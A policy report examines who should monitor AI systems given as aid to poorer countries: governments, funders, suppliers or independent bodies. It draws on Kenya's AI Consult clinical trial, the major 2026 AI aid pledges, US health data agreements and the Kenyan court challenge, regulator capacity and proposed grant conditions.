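# Who is responsible for monitoring AI after it is given away as aid

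## What is being given, and what has to be watched afterwards

Post-deployment monitoring means checking, once an artificial intelligence (AI) system is in service, how people use it, how well it works and whom it affects. Companies, foundations and governments now give AI systems to countries that often have few people trained to monitor them. Such a gift usually involves four parties, and monitoring can easily end up as nobody's responsibility. The supplier makes and updates the model or application, and the funder pays. The recipient is the government that accepts the gift, and the operator is the ministry, clinic or contractor that runs the system day to day.

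AI Consult, a tool used in Nairobi, shows what the work involves. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics, runs it inside its electronic medical records. Each time a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the records software removes the patient's identity from the notes and sends them to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The clinician then sees a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician may open, and red is a warning that the clinician must read before going on. The model in Penda's published studies was OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance to develop the tool, but Penda had chosen the model before OpenAI offered this support. The case is therefore only partly a donation, and the recipient was a private network rather than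 a state.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a Penda clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow prompt about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If a software change made the tool show green for the next such child, the clinician might send the child home. The record would show an ordinary visit, and the supplier's servers would show a request answered without error. Perhaps only a parent would notice, weeks later and in another hospital, and would have no reason to connect the two visits.

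Checking properly whether the tool affected patients' outcomes took a research project. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of AI Consult that enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians judged whether each treatment had failed, without knowing who had used the tool. A separate safety board could recommend stopping the trial. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error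 from 45% lower to 8% higher. A manager with only the raw counts would have seen slightly worse results with the tool, but both that difference and the adjusted one could have been due to chance.

Treatment failures are rare in primary care, which makes a change in their rate hard to measure. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and the chief AI officer of PATH, the health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. At two calls each, that is 278,000 telephone calls. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, reports that Penda records a little over 1,000 visits a day, so a trial of that size would have to enrol every visit for about four and a half months. Penda is also a favourable place to look for a change because it already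 runs regular clinical audits and peer review. Many clinics do not, and published audits of AI tools in ordinary use in poorer countries remain scarce.

### The sums and the programmes

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated very roughly that philanthropies and aid agencies had committed $302 million since 2017 to socially useful AI in low- and middle-income countries, or about $33 million a year. Three commitments announced in 2026 are much larger.

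The Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched Horizon1000 in January. They are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). That averages $50,000 a clinic, including the donated technology. OpenAI promised to learn openly and to judge success by improvements in care, but its announcement does not assign the monitoring to anyone. Rwanda was to test the technology in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). The programme was still at the pilot stage there in July, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). The article also lists a separate foundation pledge of up to $7.5 million over three years for a Rwandan centre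 meant to spread AI tools.

In May the foundation and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, jointly committed $200 million over four years. Anthropic describes the largest part as health work in low- and middle-income countries, including helping health ministries with staffing, supply chains and detecting outbreaks. Other parts cover schools, farming and job training, some of it in the United States. George (2026) reports in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* that Anthropic's half consists of usage credits and technical support, while the foundation contributes grants and expertise.

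The largest sum came in September, when the Gates Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) puts the split at roughly 40% for health, 40% for education, 10% for agriculture and 10% for underlying resources such as datasets in neglected languages. Some of the money will go to American classrooms and drug discovery, so not all of it is aid to poorer states. The foundation is also a party to all three commitments, so adding them up could count the same dollars twice. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the figure to grow, but he said in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) that AI efficiencies cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health. Those cuts also matter for monitoring, because the same budgets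 pay for the health staff who would have to do it.

Governments have their own programmes, most of them closer to export promotion than to charity. Under its American AI Exports Program, the US Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, meaning hardware, data, models, security and applications sold together. It had received 78 applications by early July 2026 and was reviewing them, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A package that wins official designation may get diplomatic advocacy, priority in export licensing and a referral for federal financing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Foreign buyers still pay for these packages. The US government has also made grants, including $150 million announced in November 2025 for Zipline, whose AI-driven drones carry medical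 supplies in five African countries, according to InterAction's *AI for Development*.

The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion "AI for Development" initiative for Africa that same month. PR Newswire's *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative to advance digital infrastructure* (2025) names the country's foreign aid agency and the export-financing arm of its development fund as the leading bodies. A sponsored article, The National's *Adex leads joint UAE Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), describes a blended-finance fund, which uses public money to lower the risk for other investors, with a projected $1 billion of initial Emirati capital. That projection does not show how much has been spent. China's contribution is harder to measure in money. It sponsored the resolution on AI capacity-building that the United Nations General Assembly adopted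 in July 2024, and Chinese companies publish capable models that any ministry can download for free.

### Misuse, failure and drift

Whoever does the monitoring has to look for problems of three kinds, and a method that catches one can miss the others.

Misuse means using a system for a purpose that the gift agreement, the law or the supplier's terms forbid. The Kenyan trial reported no misuse, so the example here is hypothetical. An interior ministry might obtain the notes from a donated clinic tool and have the model search them for patients who lack residence papers. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because the software would be working correctly. To catch it, a monitor needs to know who is using the system and for what.

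A harmful failure happens when people use a system as intended and it gives dangerous output or breaks down. In the trial, the six physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that had come with red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as plainly unsafe. The reviewers traced none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. But the trial was too small to detect rare harms, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge.

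Small checks can miss failures at this rate. Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases from a previous version of AI Consult and found no unsafe response, but a random sample of 100 would miss a fault in 1.1% of answers about one time in three (0.989^100 ≈ 0.33). A donor also cannot simply rely on the clinicians using the tool, because whether they accept or reject an alert is a poor guide to its quality. Clinicians followed the red-alert advice fully in 19.5% of the reviewed cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified, and much of the advice they set aside was sound.

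Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time because the people, the data, the setting or the software version has changed. A version change happens on a known date. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it will shut down two versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, and it recommends a newer model as a replacement. Any clinic tool that still depends on those versions must move within three months. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before switching. A district health office can follow this advice only if it has test cases, someone able to judge the answers, and time to do the work. The replacement may well be better on average, as newer models usually are, but still be worse at following Kenyan treatment guidelines or deciding when to interrupt.

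Drift can also look like improvement. During the 2025 study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues, who had a comparison group, read this as a sign that the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. In a clinic without a comparison group, a model that had become less sensitive would produce the same decline, and somebody would have to look at the patients, not just the usage logs, to tell which had happened.

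### Four forms of gift

What a monitor can see depends heavily on what the donor hands over. With hosted access, the supplier runs the model on its own machines, the operator reaches it over the internet, and donated credits cover the bill. Anthropic's half of the Gates partnership and part of its memorandum with Rwanda take this form. The supplier can see the requests but not the people behind them. In the Kenyan trial, the records system removed names and identity numbers before the notes went to the model. This protected patients, but it also meant that OpenAI could not have followed up a bad answer by itself.

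With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can run a copy without the developer seeing how it is used. Copies can run offline, which suits places with poor internet connections. Rethink Priorities favours tools that work offline and sees a plausible case for subsidizing "AI in a Box" servers, which could hold such a model, although it is unsure of the cost and the demand. No supplier can switch off a local copy or force an upgrade on it, which removes one cause of drift. Changes in patients and diseases can still cause drift, and no outsider will warn the people using the model.

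A third party may instead build and give away a finished application. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency, introduced FarmerChat in 2025 with partners including Google, Meta and the World Bank. The application gives farmers advice in local languages, and the agency plans to reach 300,000 of them in 2027. Clinicians in Rwanda have free use of OpenEvidence, a program that answers medical questions from published research. Pilot users there flag inadequate answers, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. Flagging is useful and takes little effort, but it catches only the errors that clinicians recognize.

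Applications have layers, and a fault can start in any of them. AI Consult combines OpenAI's model, EasyClinic's records system and a long set of written instructions from Penda. During the trial, a wrong setting in the records system gave the tool to some clinicians who were meant to work without it. The layers also have an advantage, because Penda designed the tool so that it can switch to another company's model if the supplier raises its price or withdraws the model, though it would then have to test everything again.

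The fourth form is computing infrastructure, meaning data centres, chips or time on them. The Emirati initiative promises African countries "access to AI computing power", according to a minister quoted by the news outlet EnterpriseAM. A provider that supplies only computing capacity may not know whether a user is screening X-rays for tuberculosis or matching faces from street cameras.

The table gives the usual position for each form. Real gifts often combine several of them.

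| Form of gift | Who holds the usage logs | Who can learn what happened to the people affected | Who can change or stop the system | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access paid for with credits | The supplier; the operator too, if its own software keeps a copy | The operator; the supplier only if somebody reports back | The supplier can alter, restrict or retire the model; the operator can disconnect it | The supplier or funder while the credits last, then the recipient |
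| Open weights run locally | The operator, if it keeps logs at all | The operator | The operator; nobody can recall a downloaded copy | The model is free; the recipient or a funder pays for servers, power and staff |
| Finished application from a third party | The builder; the supplier of the underlying model may hold a second set | The operator, and the builder if it follows users up | The builder can change or withdraw it; the model's supplier can change what lies beneath; the operator can stop using it | A funder, through a grant to the builder |
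| Computing infrastructure | The data centre's manager has records of load and access; each tenant has records of what its systems did | The agencies that run systems on it | The data centre's manager; sometimes a foreign provider that controls licences, parts or remote access | A donor state, lender or investor for construction; the recipient for power and upkeep |

In most rows, one party is best able to repair the system and another is able to find out that it has hurt somebody. Open weights come closest to an exception because the operator is in a position to do both, though it may lack the skill for either.

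Contracts can change these positions. George, citing ProPublica's reporting, writes that Uganda's health agreement with the United States gives American officials direct, real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years. The data is meant to exclude personal identifiers. A funder with enough leverage can evidently get access to a recipient's records, but it might not use that access to look for harm from its own gifts.

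### Receiving is not the same as buying

A ministry that buys software can write a specification, compare bidders, withhold payment until the product passes a test, and claim under a warranty if it later fails. A gift doesn't rule out these checks, but it removes the usual occasion for them. Without a price, there is no payment to withhold, and there may be no tender and so no official whose job is to ask difficult questions. A supplier that charges nothing also has little reason to promise that the product will keep working, and a ministry may feel it would be rude to insist. George observes that Anthropic's public announcement of the Rwanda memorandum leaves out how the agreement handles data, what the service will cost after the credits end, and what rights Rwanda has to leave. The agreement itself may cover all of these, but outsiders cannot tell.

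Regulators do not always oversee these tools. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope. The trial needed approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission, but only because it was research. A clinic that adopted the same tool without a study would not need those approvals.

Running the model cost 4 US cents a patient, or about $15,000 a year at 1,000 visits a day. A donor can easily cover that, and a health ministry might manage it after the credits run out. But the figure leaves out nearly everything that monitoring requires. A Gates Foundation grant funded the trial, including its telephone interviewers, physician panel and safety reviews, none of which usage credits pay for. A recipient given only credits therefore has to find the money for monitoring, which costs more than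 running the model.

Still, a gift does not always mean less scrutiny. Because a foundation paid for the research, AI Consult went through a randomized trial, which few hospitals demand of the software they buy. Penda and EasyClinic also offer outsiders a working test copy for up to three years after publication, for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. But a trial examines only one version in one place for a few months, and Agweyu and colleagues say their results are tied to a particular release of GPT-4o. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who had no part in the study, told Michigan Public that approved AI can still do harm, so oversight has to "stay active".

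There are four main views about who should monitor an AI system after it is given as aid. The first is that the receiving government should, because it has legal authority over its own clinics and schools and answers to the people in them. The second is that the funder should, because it chose the project and can make monitoring a condition of the gift and include it in the budget. The third is that the supplying company should, just as the maker of a medical device must keep collecting evidence after the sale, because the company knows the system best and is often the only party able to repair it. The fourth is that an independent body should do the work, or several countries and donors should share it, because a government, a funder and a company each have reasons not to discover that the gift has failed.

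## The view that the receiving government is responsible

People who hold this view point first to the government's authority over donated tools. A health ministry decides whether a tool enters its clinics. It can order a clinic to hand over records, change how staff use the tool or switch it off, and a foreign company or foundation can do none of this without the government's consent. The ministry also answers to the people the tool affects. If a clinic wrongly sends a sick child home because of the tool, the parents can complain to the ministry, sue it or vote against the government, but they have no vote on who runs a foreign foundation.

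This view rests on a principle aid agencies call country ownership, under which the state receiving aid sets its own priorities and leads the work. Donors and recipients made it the first of five principles in the 2005 Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, and donors agreed to use the recipient's own institutions where they could instead of building parallel ones. On this reading, a foreign body should no more supervise an AI system in a Rwandan clinic than it should supervise the clinic's nurses. Recipients still have to report on results, because the declaration also commits both sides to answer to each other for them.

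Jean Kaseya, who heads the African Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, said in February 2026, "We cannot accept a situation where we do not own our data." *Africa CDC Defends Health Data Sovereignty as African States Push Back* (Gwarisa, 2026) reports that he also had practical reasons. Some countries had lost critical health data when donors cut their funding. When his agency obtained American figures for US health spending in Africa and showed them to health ministers, none recognized the amounts listed for their own countries. A ministry that let the donor monitor a donated AI system would run similar risks. The records could disappear when the funding ended, and until then the ministry would have no good way to check them.

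### What foreign monitoring can cost

The best evidence of what governments give up under foreign monitoring comes from ordinary health aid. After dismantling its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, the United States began to negotiate health agreements directly with governments, often requiring access to health data. By August 2026, 34 countries had signed, according to eight Democratic senators in the *Letter to Secretary Rubio on Health Data Sharing Agreements with African Countries* (Office of Senator Warnock, 2026). By November 19 the number had reached 36, and Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* values the agreements at $26.7 billion or more, with about 40% coming from the recipients' own budgets.

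ProPublica, which reviewed Uganda's data-sharing agreement, reports that the real-time access extends to American officials' contractors, through logins "or other secure access mechanisms". The nine systems include the country's central health repository, its laboratory data and the software that manages individual patients' records. The agreement allows the data to be used only for delivering and auditing health care. It bans personal identifiers except when the people concerned consent, an international health emergency is under way and no other method would be timely and accurate. In return, Uganda is to receive up to $1.7 billion over five years.

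The agreements also provide for inspections. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) covers seven of them. Six let American officials demand data for audits of up to 5% of facilities, chosen at random, and Mozambique's sets the limit at 4%. Uganda's allows unannounced checks in clinics. A government that withholds the data can lose its aid, which ranges from $124 million over five years for Liberia to $1.8 billion for Nigeria.

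None of these agreements is an AI gift, but a donor that wanted to check its AI tool's performance itself would need much the same powers to inspect records, visit clinics and penalize refusal. In the health agreements, one purpose of those powers is to enforce the Helms Amendment, a US law that bars foreign aid money from paying for abortion as a method of family planning. Human Rights Watch fears that health administrators in Mozambique, where abortion is legal up to 12 weeks, will stop providing it rather than risk the country's funding. An AI donor's audits could distort care in a similar way if clinics feared the auditor more than a bad outcome for a patient.

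Refusing a US health agreement is expensive for the receiving government. Zimbabwe turned down $367 million and Ghana $109 million, according to Gounder's health newsletter. The US embassy in Harare then confirmed that it would begin "winding down our health assistance", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Zambia rejected the first terms but signed in October 2026, according to Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*.

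The State Department says it receives no personally identifiable information. In a statement quoted in The Fulcrum's *Senators Criticize Trump Administration’s Demands to Access Health Data*, it adds that the agreements cover only the kinds of aggregated data that countries have shared for years, that all sharing follows each country's laws and that no country was coerced. A spokesperson quoted in allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared Amid Privacy Fears* said that Kenya owns the data and that the new framework works directly with Kenyan authorities, whereas earlier programmes relied on US-funded charities.

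This argument has some merit, because a government had little control over a database that a donor's contractors ran. But a promise about which data will leave the country does not determine who may log in to the system that holds the data, and specialists told ProPublica that people can sometimes be identified from anonymized records. The claim about coercion is harder to judge. A government that accepts a foreign monitor may be exercising ownership, and Kaseya said that his agency would support the countries that signed as well as those that refused. "If you don't take it, you're going to die," said Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan digital rights lawyer who doubts that his country had a real choice.

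The senators asked whether the department had considered the less intrusive method of having the recipient's own system export totals automatically, so that no foreign official would need a login. An AI donor could ask for the same thing. It could learn a good deal about a clinic tool from monthly counts of warnings, overrides and reported harms without opening any patient's file, though it would have to trust the ministry's counting.

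### The Kenyan court case

Kenya was the first country to sign, on December 4, 2025. The United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya challenged the deal in court. The federation argued that Kenyan courts and regulators would have no power to recall data sent abroad, restrict it or oversee its use, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026).

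The High Court blocked the deal on December 19. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the High Court's orders while the case continued. allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports that the three judges thought the danger to patients who needed treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria outweighed the risks of going ahead. A further hearing was due on October 30.

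On December 8, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement void with immediate effect. According to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from the Kenyan human rights organization KELIN, she relied on Article 10 of the constitution, which covers public participation, transparency and accountability. She held that the executive could not bind Kenyans to such an agreement without meaningful public participation. She also refused the government's request for a 30-day suspension to allow diplomatic and legislative consultations, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026).

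The case supports the argument for national authority, because a senator and a consumer group used their country's constitution to stop an arrangement their government had signed. Its reach is limited, however, because the reported ground concerns how the government made the agreement. A similar deal might survive if the public had a proper say first. The case also took a year, and although a court can void an agreement, it cannot monitor how software behaves in a clinic. Even the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which is supposed to protect Kenyans' records, joined the Attorney General in asking for the suspension.

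### Who would do the work

Within a government, the work would fall to several bodies with different powers. A health ministry can compare a tool's logs with what later happened to the patients, so it is the obvious body to look for harmful failures and drift. A data protection authority is better able to catch misuse, but it has no particular expertise in medical advice. The authority can also control what outsiders see. Kenya's agreement made the information shared for American audits subject to Kenyan law and the data protection commissioner's consent, but Human Rights Watch points out that this protection did not cover the rest of the data sharing.

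Medicines regulators, many of which also oversee medical devices, can collect reports of harm and order a product off the market. They can do this for software only if the law treats it as a medical device, and Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. Courts can order remedies that none of the other bodies can, but somebody first has to notice the harm and bring a case.

Rwanda's national AI policy recommends creating a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry for information technology, according to *The National AI Policy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The office would coordinate other institutions, promote responsible AI in the public and private sectors, and monitor how well the country carries out the policy. Monitoring the policy is different from monitoring the AI systems themselves. An official could find that every ministry had met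 its targets for training staff and adopting AI, yet not know whether a clinic's AI tool was giving bad advice. The office would also be part of a ministry whose job is to speed up adoption, so it would have to report on failures in a programme that its own minister promotes. According to the entry, the public administration will evaluate the policy, but the results are not public. If they remain unpublished, Rwandans would have trouble using them to hold anyone to account.

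The office would also have few people to draw on. *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, a brief from the United Nations Development Programme, describes a small pool of advanced AI experts and says that AI literacy among regulators and public managers is "still emerging". It recommends regular audits and training for civil servants in procurement and oversight. Rwanda is among the better prepared countries in Africa, so the shortage is probably worse in many other African countries that will receive AI as aid.

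### How much capacity there is

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses its Global Benchmarking Tool to rate national medicines regulators from level 1 to level 4, where level 3 means a "stable, well-functioning and integrated" system. In WHO's African region, which has 47 member states, 45 regulators had assessed themselves by 2025 but only 15 had gone through WHO's formal assessment, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025). Seven operated at level 3, up from two in 2018. allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026) reports that Mozambique reached level 3 in August 2026, the tenth country on the whole continent to do so. Those ten, fewer than one in five African countries, include Rwanda but not Kenya.

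These ratings concern medicines and vaccines. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the ten regulate software, let alone software that runs on a large language model, and a good rating for medicines does not guarantee that a country does. Tanzania is also at level 3. Health workers there have used programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. A main attraction of these programs is that they can work in remote places without a trained reader. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, write that a patient may receive a result that no radiologist or clinical officer has reviewed, and has no formal way to request a human check. They find nothing in Tanzania's existing rules that would close this gap. They add that most African countries have no dedicated AI regulator and rely on rules written for conventional devices or for data protection.

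A regulator short of staff can use another regulator's assessment of a product while keeping the final decision for itself, a practice called regulatory reliance. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 WHO published a first interim list of 12 regulators whose reviews others can use when approving medical devices. WHO's stated aim is to give people quicker access to safe and effective devices (DevelopmentAid, *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices*, 2026). A regulator with no software engineers could then approve an X-ray program without repeating a technical review that another country has already done well.

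Reliance helps much less once the program is in use. These X-ray programs typically give each image a score, and the health service chooses the score above which a patient goes for a laboratory test. A threshold that works well in one country may miss cases in another where more people have HIV or lungs scarred by earlier tuberculosis. A foreign regulator can pass on a warning about a faulty version, but it cannot see which Tanzanian patients the program wrongly cleared. Some donated tools will have no foreign review to rely on. Penda built AI Consult for its own clinics, so a regulator in Europe or North America would have had no reason to assess it. The strongest argument for reliance in monitoring is that an authority that spends less time on approvals could send more inspectors to clinics.

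### Whether weak capacity defeats the view

Supporters reply, reasonably, that a shortage of inspectors is a reason to pay for inspectors, and that a government will never learn to do the work if foreigners always do it. The rise from two regulators at level 3 to seven shows that capacity can grow, but it took seven years, and the donated tools are already arriving. Money is also getting tighter. Think Global Health calculates that in eleven of the countries with US agreements, the two governments' combined health spending will fall by nearly 19% on average by 2030. A ministry with less money will struggle to hire people to check software when it also needs nurses, and the same shortage affects the upkeep of donated equipment. Pooling staff across a region might stretch the money further.

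The capacity objection is mostly about who can do the work today. It leaves the government's authority intact, and any outside monitor would still need the ministry to act on its findings. A more serious objection is that the government may misuse the system. In Uganda, same-sex conduct carries a sentence of up to life imprisonment. Human Rights Watch reports that advocates fear gay and transgender patients who lose their community clinics will have to use public ones, where staff might report them to the police. If officials used a donated clinic tool to find such patients, they might consider it law enforcement. Adding inspectors who answer to the same officials would not help those patients.

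## The view that the funder is responsible

People who want the funder to take responsibility for monitoring start from its power over the money. The funder decides whether to pay for the system and can attach terms to the funding, which a ministry's inspectors cannot do. A foreign funder also does not answer to the officials who might misuse the donated system.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make a detailed case for this view in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. They argue that auditors appear where somebody demands audits and pays for them, and that in most poorer countries nobody does. The shortage of auditors, a common explanation for the lack of audits in these countries, is in their view a result of this missing demand. They put dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year and trace most of it to about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of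 these makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding.

The total is uncertain, and Rethink Priorities' rough estimate was less than a tenth of that figure. But the argument depends more on how few funders there are than on how much they spend, and the Gates Foundation's billion-dollar pledge makes it an even more important funder.

Every evaluation that Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organization, Eticas, has done in these regions happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it, which fits their argument. As they disclose, Eticas sells audits and its nonprofit arm published their paper, so they stand to gain if funders agree with them. They also concede that paying for evaluators would not solve everything. A landslide warning is useless if nobody can carry it to the village, and they call this kind of state capacity "the binding constraint".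 Funders might be able to create a supply of evaluators within a few years, but building a ministry that can act on their findings will probably take longer.

### The five conditions

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to add five conditions to their grant agreements. The same wording would work in a loan, a procurement contract or a national budget, so a recipient government could adopt it too.

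The first requirement is that someone independent must evaluate the system from design through use, with the cost included in the deployment budget. The depth of the evaluation should match the system's power over people. A chatbot that helps traders find government documents would need a light check, while a system that ranks children for visits by social workers would need a full audit.

Second, evaluators should study what happens to people as well as how the model performs on tests. A high score on an English-language medical exam is weak evidence that patients in a Rwandan clinic will recover. Communities and local experts would help establish the facts, partly because official records often omit the people most at risk.

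The third condition is meant to avoid a new bureaucracy. Funders already vet the organizations they pay and evaluate the results of their programmes, so they should add questions about AI to both procedures.

Fourth, before anyone knows the findings, the contract should guarantee that they will be published. Eticas learned this from its audit of a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report.

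Finally, funders should pay for open resources that work with any company's model. A set of test questions in Kinyarwanda, for example, would let Rwanda's health ministry compare one supplier's model with another's, or an old version with its replacement. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the regions where the systems run must own this capacity. Otherwise the conditions would mainly create work for auditors from rich countries.

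### The World Bank's framework

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the World Bank's rules on environmental and social harm, which changed how a generation of infrastructure projects handled such harm, contain no reference to AI. This appears to be right. The Bank's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2016) has ten standards, on subjects such as labour, pollution and resettlement, and none is about software or data. In January 2026 the Bank revised its procedures for applying the framework, but the rules on staff roles, risk classification and due diligence in its *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026) do not mention AI either.

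The framework could still cover an AI system. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Standards (ESS)* requires the borrower to assess, manage and monitor risks at each stage of a project. Bank staff must rate the project's risk, agree a plan of commitments with the borrower and check compliance throughout the project cycle. They must also look for risks to disadvantaged people. If a welfare algorithm wrongly cut off disabled claimants, the Bank could treat that as a social risk under its existing rules.

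General wording may not be enough. In an article republished by IFEX, researchers at Privacy International examined public documents from the Bank's social protection projects, including its environmental and social reviews, and found general references to human rights risks but nothing specific on data protection or privacy. If reviewers overlooked privacy in projects that hold poor people's records, they could easily overlook an algorithm's error rate.

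The framework also falls short of what Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose. It applies only to investment projects begun since October 2018, and the monitoring is done by the borrower and the Bank, which both want the project to succeed. An AI clause also wouldn't cover every project the Bank helps to pay for. In July 2026 the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank approved an arrangement under which one of them leads each project they finance together and applies its own rules, according to the Bank Information Center's *Did the World Bank and IDB address civil society’s concerns*.

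Newer advice from the Bank is more specific but does not bind borrowers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* urges governments to monitor AI continuously, but it is research, not a lending rule. The Bank usually explains its standards through guidance notes, which are neither Bank policy nor mandatory, so a new note on AI would not be a condition of funding. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Mobilizing Technology for Development* describes the Bank's guidance on the risks of complex technology projects as fragmented. These risks include dependence on one vendor and weak data privacy.

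The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, may offer a better chance to add a clause on AI. It is revising its own standards and expects public consultation to run until March 2028. According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, more than 130 financial institutions use lending rules based on those standards, so the clause could spread to many private lenders.

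### What other funders require

The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* (January 2024) set out the standard terms of its grants, though individual agreements can add to them. In global health and development grants, the grantee must monitor the project's compliance with ethical, legal and safety requirements and report on it every year. The foundation may review the project's performance, but this does not relieve the grantee of responsibility. If the project provides health services, the grantee must also protect the foundation against legal claims over the grantee's acts or omissions. Only grants for the foundation's US programme include a standard clause requiring grantees to cooperate with an evaluator it chooses. So on paper the foundation assigns its grantees much of the responsibility that supporters of this view want funders to accept.

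The funder does pay for some help with monitoring. It appointed Research ICT Africa, a policy research organization, to help some of its AI grantees get better at monitoring benefits and risks.

Britain and Canada's AI for Development programme has a budget of £63.6 million and runs until March 2029. According to an April 2025 review by the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, a laboratory in the programme is mentoring 13 African developers and gives their mentors a responsible-AI audit tool from GIZ, Germany's development agency. The programme judges its innovations by how many it scales up, how many people they reach and how much further funding they attract, so an AI tool could do well on all three measures while its accuracy fell.

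Other funders ask their questions early. The Inter-American Development Bank turned an ethics screening that Eticas carried out during the pandemic into a standing internal check. BMZ, Germany's development ministry, has a digital rights checklist for the state development bank, KfW, with questions about whether anyone has assessed the risks and who is in charge of the data. These questions are useful, but the answers may be out of date once a supplier replaces the model.

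Galdon Clavell and Magaard also looked at three newer philanthropic efforts: Current AI, which started with $400 million; Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years; and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's $73.5 million in grants. To their knowledge, none requires independent evaluation of deployed systems.

Donors have discussed the problem since at least January 2019, when they set up a working group on responsible AI. *Can donors support AI for global development that does no harm?* (Cheney, 2019) quotes an OECD specialist who warned that strategies and principles "aren't really sufficient" for deploying AI on the ground. Most of what funders ask for today still stops short of an evaluation by somebody outside the project.

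### The historical precedents

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a condition can change a whole field. In 2005 medical journal editors made registration a condition of publishing a trial, so researchers had to put the trial and its aims on public record. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say registrations on the main American registry tripled within two years. They also cite a study by Kaplan and Irvin in which the share of large, publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% after. But Kaplan and Irvin divided the trials at the year 2000, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of the editors' rule.

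The editors were not funders, either. They could refuse to publish papers that researchers badly wanted published, whereas a ministry or developer may be happy for an audit to stay private. The example is therefore better support for settling publication in advance than for making funders responsible for monitoring. Rules on free public access to research papers are a closer comparison, because compliance passed 80% once funders linked it to grant payments. However, posting a paper online costs much less than following patients for years.

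Since 2003, banks that adopt the Equator Principles have required borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects as a condition of financing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit the principles with helping to build a new profession in developing countries, which is good evidence that financial conditions can create demand for assessors. But a bank has a reason to keep monitoring a project because its own money is at risk until the borrower repays the loan, whereas a foundation that has given its money away loses nothing financially if a clinic tool later fails.

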